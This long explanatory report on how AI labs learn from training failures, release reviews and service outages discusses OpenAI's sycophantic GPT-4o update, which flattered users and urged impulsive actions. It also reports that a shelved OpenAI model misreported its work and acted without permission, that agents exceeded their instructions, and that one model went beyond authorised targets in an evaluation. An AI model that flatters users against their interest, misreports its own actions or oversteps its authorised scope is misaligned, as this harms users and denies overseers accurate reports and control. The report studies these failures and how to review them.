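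Two later logs come from Marin, a project that trains models in public. In *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss began to rise late in training, and the engineers found that the gradient in the model's output layer was exploding. The rise disappeared after they added a standard penalty called z-loss, equal to 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the total the model divides by when it turns its raw scores into probabilities.

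In the other case, from 2025, the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model jumped, then fell and settled slightly above its old level. The jump was tiny, but Marin's team worried because other people had warned them about this kind of spike. They wrote in their log, "Everyone has told us this is Bad News", and then "I dunno why." The team skipped the offending step and tried a different update rule, which "looked great until it didn't", then decided on more drastic action.

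### From engineers on call to software

Handling machine failures was easier to make routine. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, gives figures for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024. The run used about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and it recovered automatically from 99 per cent of them. On OPT-175B, people had handled about 35 of roughly 105 restarts, so the share that needed a person fell from about a third to about one in a hundred. The comparison is rough because the number of automatic restarts on OPT-175B is an estimate.

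Engineers had turned much of the diagnosis into tests. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes health checks that run every five minutes. If a node fails a serious check, the software removes it immediately and reschedules its work. After a milder failure, the software waits for the node's current job to finish before removing it. Some hardware faults appear only under certain loads or temperatures, and Meta (2025) describes using artificial workloads to trigger them outside normal service. Heat also slowed healthy GPUs at midday, which made Llama 3's training speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

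Engineers can calculate how often to save a checkpoint. If each save stops training for c seconds and they save every T seconds, saving takes up about c/T of the time. If failures come every M seconds on average, each one loses half an interval of work on average, or about T/(2M) of the time. The total loss is smallest when the two fractions are equal, at T = √(2cM). Foreman measured a save of about 24 seconds for a model of 20 billion parameters. With a failure every three hours, the best interval would be 12 minutes.

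One evening in May 2026 the Argonne software dealt with a fault by itself. A run on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer logged its 37th step and then stopped producing output, with no error message. After 30 minutes, a monitoring program killed the job. It had no evidence about which machine had caused the fault, so it replaced the first one on the list, and the run restarted within seconds. The run reached step 296 before its allotted time ran out. The program's settings still depend on engineers' judgement, since somebody had to decide that 30 minutes without output was too long. Another rule stops the retries if two attempts in a row fail before the first training step, because the likely cause is then a mistake in the settings, which a restart would repeat.

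These repairs are frequent and have a clear test of success, so they are worth automating, as the economists who doubted the extent of tacit knowledge would predict. Choosing the learning rate for a larger model is harder to automate. Argonne's engineers test a range of rates on a short run and pick the highest that stays clear of divergence. But when they moved to 80 billion parameters, runs with three different update rules failed within 14 steps, and the first to fail had looked the safest in the short test. Foreman attributes the failures to the limits of 16-bit arithmetic at that size, and recommends a longer initial period of small steps and a limit on the gradient. He also lists the stability of update rules among the lessons that do not transfer from one set-up to another.

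### Four faults in a small model

Hugging Face, which publishes open models and tools, wrote *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) to teach, so the playbook is much easier to follow than a log. It explains how a team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 GPUs. The team had tested its design on shorter runs, but the full run slowed sharply within hours.

The slowdowns coincided with delays in reading from disk. The shared storage was nearly full and was moving parts of the training text elsewhere while the run was still using them. The engineers copied the text to every machine and kept a spare machine with the text already loaded, but the speed still dropped. They then reproduced the problem on any single machine they tried, which ruled out broken hardware. The remaining difference from the tests was the planned number of training steps. The program that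 fed text to the model was building an index that grew with that number, so they replaced the program with the one they had used for their previous model.

The loss now looked noisier, which reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, when their software had failed to shuffle text properly. They checked the replacement program and found that it read long documents straight through, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. Etsy's engineers had used the same rule of thumb when they checked whether a problem resembled an earlier failure. A reader of the playbook can now learn from that earlier bug, though not from the others the team might have remembered.

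The fourth fault did not show in the loss. After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was still improving but scored worse on tests than a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had at the same point. The engineers had already tested almost every difference between the two models, but not tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share a layer. When they trained the smaller model with and without it, the version with it did worse. The software had given the GPUs that shared a layer the same random starting numbers, when each needed its own. The fix took a few lines of code and less than a day, but the team had to restart the run from the beginning.

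About four years earlier, Meta's engineers had lost early OPT runs to a bug in their own tensor-parallel code, and anyone could read about it. Hugging Face's experienced team still had not thought to test tensor parallelism separately, because shorter runs had used it and produced sensible results. The team saved the run through its habit of comparing each model with its predecessor at the same stage. That habit is easy to write down, but a newcomer has no predecessor to compare with unless another team shares its saved checkpoints.

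Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. It acknowledges that nobody on its team fully understands why training becomes unstable. Tunstall, who co-wrote Hugging Face's playbook, adds in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that final papers leave out most of the decisions that mattered.

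### What OpenAI's staff said about GPT-4.5

In April 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded a conversation with three of the people who had trained GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. The project had taken about two years and involved hundreds of people. One of the three, Alex Paino, thought that five to ten people could now retrain the older GPT-4. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, attributes the greater ease of retraining to experience and better systems. Software had taken over some of the work, but the five to ten people would presumably already know how to do the rest.

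GPT-4.5 was still difficult to train. In transcript extracts on a page called *GPT-4.5*, the system architect Amin Tootoonchian describes the run as "at the edge of what we could keep up with". Altman's guests said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time, and one added that a lower figure would mean they were not looking closely enough. According to Deciphr AI, one compared interpreting noisy measurements to reading tea leaves. An official who saw a single alarm would have little basis for deciding whether the run was in trouble.

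The team's intuition also failed sometimes. The run had several faults with apparently different symptoms, and the staff voted on the most likely cause. The right answer, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software the team had built on. The bug affected code that few other users ever reached. Someone found it by reading the code, and one fix cured all the symptoms. The crashes had come only once in every hundred or thousand steps, and Tootoonchian said they would have been very easy to dismiss, but the team had learned from experience not to ignore them.

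### What an official could learn by reading

An official who read these documents would learn which problems are normal in a training run and what to ask a lab. Useful questions include which known faults were still unfixed when the run began (OpenAI's staff said they almost always launch with some), who changed the settings during the run and why, and which earlier model the team used for comparison. The official would also have reason to doubt a lab that reported a long run with no restarts.

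A regulator could also usefully ask whether anyone had talked to the model instead of only scoring it. Hugging Face's staff did this while adapting SmolLM3 for conversation, and found that their software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from the training text. A regulator has more reason to care about that fault than about a loss spike, because a spike mainly costs the company money, while a model that has never learned to follow standing instructions may reach users.

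The OPT engineers recorded their measurements automatically, but they also wrote down why they changed a setting or abandoned a run. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* recommends this practice to students because training curves do not show why a change was made. A regulator that asked a lab for its training curves but not its log would miss the reasoning it most needed to judge.

The public does not get training logbooks for the most capable models. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists public training records from 2021 to 2023 by Meta, Hugging Face, Bloomberg, the BigScience project and the Chinese group THUDM, but none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* has a section on data and training, but *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news summary from the model's release, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as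 undisclosed.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their current practice the published logbooks leave out. But a company knows how many parameters its model has and what text it was trained on, so these are concealed knowledge. Much of the troubleshooting probably is too, since OpenAI's staff could explain the PyTorch bug in a short conversation once they chose to. Meta's engineers kept a log while their machines were costing $2,500 an hour, so a law that made the leading labs keep one and show it to officials in confidence would not require anything unusual.

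## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: deciding whether to release

Problems in a training run usually show up on some graph, but a finished model can look good on every graph and still be unfit for release. OpenAI found this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Some of its own testers thought the new version felt wrong, but it had measured well, and OpenAI released it in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company began to withdraw the update four days later.

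OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In a short notice on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training and the review in much more detail. That November, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Its account differs from OpenAI's on what the testers had noticed.

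### Four days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once about sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them against their own interest. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, by OpenAI's description, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

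By Sunday the company had seen enough to act, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

The previous version was also too sycophantic, though less so than the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff called the April update HH and the version they restored, from late March, GG. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG anyway because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in service for only a few days, so it cannot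 account for most of these cases.

### How separate improvements combined

OpenAI had made the update by post-training GPT-4o. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers had separately tested changes for this update that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

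Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.4 higher. If engineers add one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the candid reply still scores higher overall, by 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.125. If they add both, with a quarter of the weight each, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.05, because 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.05. An engineer who tested either new signal alone would have found nothing wrong. The real case was more complicated because the update also involved better memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals. OpenAI has not published the weights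 it gave its reward signals.

### What the numbers showed and what the testers sensed

Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them down with automated tests. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

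OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI has not said how large the difference was.

The last kind of check was what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. In OpenAI's account, some testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong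 the conversation and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a channel on the company's chat system to discuss sycophancy.

Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but never raised it in the formal review. The two versions differ, though, on whether the testers' knowledge was tacit. If they could say only that the model felt off, they were like the nurses who could spot an infection before they could explain how. But if they complained of excessive praise, they had already described the fault and lacked only a measurement to compare with the A/B results. The employees' account is more specific, which makes it more credible, but they gave it months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong.

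OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The managers also had a commercial reason to trust those users, because by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success at the company.

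The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks both to train the model and to help judge it, so a model that flattered users was likely to pass. The testers' impressions were useful partly because they did not come from those clicks. A/B tests also average over all users, so they can miss harm to a small group. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and they might well click thumbs up if the chatbot encouraged their delusions.

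### New tests and a new rule

After the rollback OpenAI changed both its tests and its rules for release:

| Part of the review | Practice in April 2025 | Change announced in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No test in the release process | Sycophancy evaluations become part of the process |
| Hallucination and deception | Tests mainly tracked progress over time | Either can block a launch, as can problems with reliability or personality |
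| Testers' impressions | Managers could set them aside when the metrics were good | OpenAI commits to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good |
| Trials with users | Small A/B tests | In some cases, also an "alpha" phase for volunteers who give direct feedback |
| Public notice | Little detail on updates expected to be subtle | An explanation of known limitations with each incremental update |

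The sycophancy test codifies what staff learned. Once they know that a model may praise bad ideas, they can write prompts that contain bad ideas and count how often the model praises them. The commitment on qualitative signals leaves the testers' skill uncodified but gives their doubts more weight in release decisions. OpenAI will need to rely on those doubts the next time a model has a fault that nobody has written a test for.

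OpenAI could have learned some of this earlier. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival lab, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was developing its own test when it released HH. On the general problem, the economists who doubt the extent of tacit knowledge have a good case, because OpenAI could have measured sycophancy but had not yet made it a priority. The testers' contribution was to notice that this particular version was sycophantic.

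### How much one good hunch proves

The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison 2025). The case is weaker evidence for trusting vibe checks over those tests than it seems, because OpenAI explained itself only after the update failed in public. If testers had disliked an update that then did well, the company would have had no reason to publish a postmortem, and outsiders would never have heard of the objection.

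Suppose testers review 40 updates, four of which have a serious fault. If they object to three of the faulty updates and 12 of the 36 sound ones, only three of their 15 objections are right. If they object to three faulty updates and one sound one, three of their four objections are right. The events of April 2025 are consistent with either record. An objection from testers with even the poorer record might justify a few more days of testing, but it would be a bad basis for cancelling a launch.

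The testers may also have missed the sycophancy in GG, which went out to everyone in late March. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions an objection to it. Perhaps testers did object and nobody has said so, or perhaps the tone had shifted gradually enough for them to get used to it.

OpenAI could settle much of this from its own files, provided that it kept them. The useful records would be:

- each tester's verdict on each candidate, including approvals, dated and written before the tester saw the A/B results;
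- the reason the tester gave, in the tester's own words;
- the final decision, who made it and what evidence they relied on;
- complaints, rollbacks and harms in the months after release.

GPT-4o had only five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, so its history alone would be too short to give a reliable rate. OpenAI could get more evidence by running its new sycophancy tests on all the saved versions from that spring, including rejected candidates that never reached the public, and seeing whether the ones its testers had disliked scored worse.

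### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

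The decision fits the rules of May 2025, since OpenAI blocked a launch over deception. It is a less direct test of the promise to listen to testers, because GPT-6.1 Astra also did badly on the company's alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. In 2025, by contrast, the testers' doubts had conflicted with the scores. OpenAI was also under much more pressure by 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. An observer cannot tell how much of the decision was due to the new rules and how much to the circumstances.

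Outsiders can learn far more about the models OpenAI releases than about the shelved model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the shelved model's predecessor, has sections on deception and on obeying restrictions, as well as evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at that model's launch, reported a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases, compared with 48 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. For the shelved model, the public has Jain's description of the faults but no system card to help judge how serious they were.

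Published scores can also be wrong. In the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had corrected health results less than three weeks after publication because someone had misconfigured the evaluation. It had also updated some of the alignment tests. A regulator comparing two models would need to know whether both were tested on the same version of an evaluation.

### Would a regulator have blocked the 2025 update?

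An official who had seen only OpenAI's dashboards in April 2025 would almost certainly have allowed the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, users liked the new version, and no chart showed sycophancy. The testers' comments would have given the official a reason to hesitate, but officials are less free than company managers to hold back a product on a hunch, because they must usually give reasons that the company can challenge.

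A regulator might have needed only the power to ask for one more test. An official who read that the model "felt" off could have asked the testers for the replies that bothered them, then asked OpenAI to compare the old and new versions on similar prompts. Making these requests takes interactional expertise more than skill in training models. An official who followed the field would have known that Anthropic had a sycophancy test. Even without that knowledge, an official could have gone through the Model Spec and asked which rules OpenAI had no way to check.

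It is less clear that the update would have fallen within a regulator's remit. When the US government intervened in a release in June 2026, its concern was security. It asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 and approve it customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European rules in mind, covers harmful manipulation, but unintended flattery may not qualify. Manipulation is also hard to test for before release, as an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) nine days before the company finished rolling out HH. OpenAI had expected the update to be too subtle to announce proactively, so a regulator that reviewed only major launches would probably not have reviewed it.

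## Anthropic's service faults of 2025: finding what was wrong under load

In April 2025 OpenAI could tell at once which update its users were complaining about. Anthropic had a harder problem that August, when users began to report worse answers from Claude, its family of models. The models were sound, but the software that served them had three separate faults. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a running public notice, that it had identified all the causes. Five days later it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains them in more technical detail than the company usually gives.

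### Three faults in three weeks

Claude comes in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest. The faults affected different versions at different times:

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8 per cent at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
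| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Change withdrawn by 2 September |
| Most likely words dropped | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then a new method |

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending a few ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers the company was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The misrouted requests got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across machines, which accidentally sent many more short requests to those servers. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too.

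About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and editing code with little supervision, had at least one message misdirected. A small share of misdirected messages can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If a router misdirects 0.8 per cent of messages at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misdirected (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The real errors were less evenly spread, because the share rose later and the misdirected messages came in runs.

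The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the arithmetic sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the reply. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Engineers withdrew the change and added a check for unexpected characters to their release process.

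The third fault had a longer history. When Claude writes, the software draws each token at random from the most probable ones, usually those whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. To find them, it has to rank probabilities spread across tens of chips. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

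The fault occurred because some parts of the program used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. For example, if the most likely token had a probability of 0.4005, the 16-bit format would store it as 0.4004, because the values it can represent near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart. If one part of the program set the cut-off at the exact maximum, 0.4005, and another compared the rounded value with it, the most likely token would fall below the cut-off and be dropped.

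On 26 August engineers deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second error. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

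Engineers saw the error in Haiku 3.5 and undid the rewrite there on 4 September. They did the same for Opus 3 after users complained. They could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but undid the rewrite there too as a precaution. They had been using an approximation because the exact method was once far too slow. During the investigation they discovered that the exact method now took little extra time, so they switched to it.

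### A fault too small for the test

Anthropic first tested changes on standard benchmarks and with a small group of users, but neither step caught the faults. The following arithmetic helps to explain why. It uses illustrative figures because Anthropic has not published its scores.

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, and a fault cuts this to 40 per cent on 0.8 per cent of requests. The average falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. That is about four times the fall, so an engineer who saw the score drop from 80 to 79.7 would have no reason to worry.

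To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, engineers need enough questions to make the fall about 2.8 times the standard error. That is 0.16 × (2.8 / 0.0032)² questions, or roughly 120,000, if they already know the normal score exactly. If they have to measure the old and new versions side by side, they need about 245,000 for each version.

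Once 16 per cent of requests were being misrouted, the average in this example would have fallen by 6.4 points, and 1,000 questions would have been more than enough to detect the drop. But the test requests would have had to go through the same router as users' requests. Among other changes, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on the live system, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

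In the fault's early weeks, testing each group of servers separately would have been a more efficient way to find it than running a bigger test. The score on the faulty group would have fallen by the full 40 points, and 25 questions would probably have been enough to reveal the drop. But engineers would first have had to suspect that the servers differed.

Anthropic also said that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding test may check only whether the final program works, so a model that makes an error and then corrects it still passes, even though a user would notice the wasted time.

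### Contradictory complaints

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and aims for the same quality on all of them. It sells Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The corrupted output and the dropped words affected only customers who used Anthropic's own service. The misrouting affected all three services, but it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. One person could therefore see faults while another, using the same model on the same afternoon, saw none.

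An engineer who first looked for a recent change, as Etsy's engineers did, would have found at least four, made on 5, 25, 26 and 29 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change because it looked routine. The overlapping faults also made it harder to confirm a correct diagnosis. When engineers withdrew the corrupting change on 2 September, Sonnet 4 users still had the routing fault, so some would have kept complaining even though the repair had worked.

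The obvious next step was to read the bad replies, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could therefore most easily study the failures that users had noticed and reported. A regulator investigating the same faults would probably have no more access to private conversations, and would need to rely on users' reports or run its own tests.

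### The missing search

The postmortem explains the causes in detail, and even includes the code for the December workaround and a short program that reproduces the error in the approximate method. A reader can learn from it that removing an old workaround is risky, and that a model may behave differently on different servers.

Anthropic's account has much less on how the engineers searched for the faults. Anthropic admits two mistakes about the dropped tokens: the engineers took the normal effect of a compiler setting for a bug, and they later thought their rewrite had removed the underlying problem. Otherwise, it does not say which explanations they considered and rejected, what finally led them to the router, or why servers set up for long texts answered short requests badly. Allspaw had the Etsy engineers' own chat to follow, whereas Anthropic was writing for customers who mainly wanted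 to know what had broken and whether it was fixed.

The notices issued during the incident were less informative still. On 9 September the status page, as quoted by Willison (2025), described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true for most of August but gave little idea of the 16 per cent peak. The notice also listed Sonnet 4 as affected by the Haiku fault, whereas the postmortem lists it only as possibly affected.

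Six weeks later, OpenAI published a fuller account of its own search for a fault. Users had been complaining about Codex, its coding agent, since mid-September, although the company's own use and main product measures showed no clear problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a small group that spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. They ruled out the web search feature and two months of changes to the prompts. They also found the software was adding two stray newline characters to each request, but concluded that these did no harm.

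The search also found several small but real faults. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them. Accuracy fell when the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. A mistake in the code that restricts the model's choice of tokens could make a reply switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. A reader of Anthropic's postmortem might have recognised that last symptom and wrongly looked for a bad setting on the chips.

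Tibo's team concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints, but they had missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer writing as johnzfitch, traces it to a security step, first released on 1 October 2025, that the Codex program ran at startup. OpenAI's tests had covered every version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first one affected. In January 2026 the developer sent OpenAI the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day. This is the developer's own account, and it does not establish how many of the earlier complaints were due to the fault. The developer could do this because the program's code is public, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have examined Anthropic's router in the same way.

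### Postmortems in 2026

Anthropic went through a similar episode with Claude Code the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping changes that affected different users on different dates. Early complaints again looked like normal variation, and at first neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic said it was able to diagnose them because users had sent in specific examples.

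One of the three changes was a deliberate decision. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter delays on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. An outsider can judge this decision better than they can judge anything in the 2025 postmortem, because Anthropic stated the options and the evidence it had used.

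The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a conversation after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen to do things. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took over a week to find the cause. The third change, on 16 April, told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It had passed several weeks of testing, but when engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop.

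Some of the lessons of 2025 may have helped, since Anthropic said it could confirm immediately that the servers had not caused the problem this time. But its improved tests had not protected the layer of software above the servers, where product staff were changing prompts and settings.

Anthropic also published the April postmortem under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were cancelling subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Incidents that attract less anger may get less explanation. In June, about 10 per cent of requests to various Claude models failed over roughly two hours. Anthropic's public notice, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), gives the times and error rates but no cause.

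OpenAI's routine write-ups fall between these extremes. OpenAI attributed an incident on 2 June to a new configuration that made one internal service connect repeatedly to a shared system until it ran short of capacity. In another 2026 outage, OpenAI restored service by undoing a faulty routing change, but a separate bug in its deployment system then caused a second disruption. Both accounts name a cause, but they read as though the engineers found it without following any false leads.

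Companies also choose which failures to explain at length, so an outsider who relied on postmortems alone would get a skewed picture of what usually goes wrong. A regulator could correct this by requiring an account of every incident above a certain size. As with training runs, it would also have to ask for the engineers' working notes.

### When agents do the debugging

Those working notes increasingly come from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. At a conference covered in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described how his team had built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code. His engineers manage agents, testing their output in layers and reviewing it in batches. Yang also warned of sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

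Agents investigate faults too. OpenAI's engineers use a fast version of Codex by default when something breaks, which lets them examine several possible causes at once. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system called the Performance Factory that investigates slowdowns in ChatGPT. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* that an alert starts an agent, which investigates, records its findings and proposes a repair for an engineer to review. After the repair goes live, another agent checks whether the speed has recovered.

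In just over three months the agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600. They were much less successful at repairs, which OpenAI's own account calls "the hard part". OpenAI's performance team told VentureBeat in November that about 400 cases had reached a proposed fix. Of the fixes that went live, about 50 drew on or matched an agent's suggestion, and only about 15 were exactly what the agent had written.

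OpenAI's performance team had spent years investigating slowdowns by hand and had built more than 30 specialised tools. The new system turns much of that experience into procedures for the agents to follow. Other companies are doing the same with instruction files for agents, often called skills. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 of them at Yahoo, where Bakal works. The 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, though this figure reflects their impressions rather than the quality of the work.

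This is the kind of codification Cowan and his fellow economists expected, because agents have made written know-how more valuable to the company. It could help outsiders a great deal, since a regulator could ask for the instructions and the agents' records, including those of the roughly 1,100 investigations that found no cause. Human engineers seldom document unsuccessful investigations so systematically.

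The instructions have mixed effects on the agents' performance. Bakal reports that Liu and colleagues found instruction files cut agents' running time by 28 per cent, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files lowered success rates and raised costs by over 20 per cent. He also cites a survey of 2,303 files in which only 14.5 per cent set out any security or governance constraints, the content a regulator would most want to read.

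Agents can also miss things that nobody has written down. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, gave a coding agent tasks from specialised software projects, and it passed only 19.1 per cent. Supplying all the existing code that each solution depended on raised the figure to about 23 per cent, and adding summaries of that code barely helped. In one task the agent's program ran without error but failed every test because it broke two of the project's unwritten conventions. The agent's recorded reasoning showed no sign that it suspected it was missing something.

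The agent in that experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2, a much weaker model than the best ones of late 2026, so the pass rate is probably out of date. Jiang and colleagues also use "tacit" loosely, since they could state both conventions in a sentence once they had found them. Anthropic's experience in April suggests that better models and fuller information both help. When its engineers went back to the code change that had made Claude forget its reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew the change was faulty, and they did not report how often Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag a sound one.

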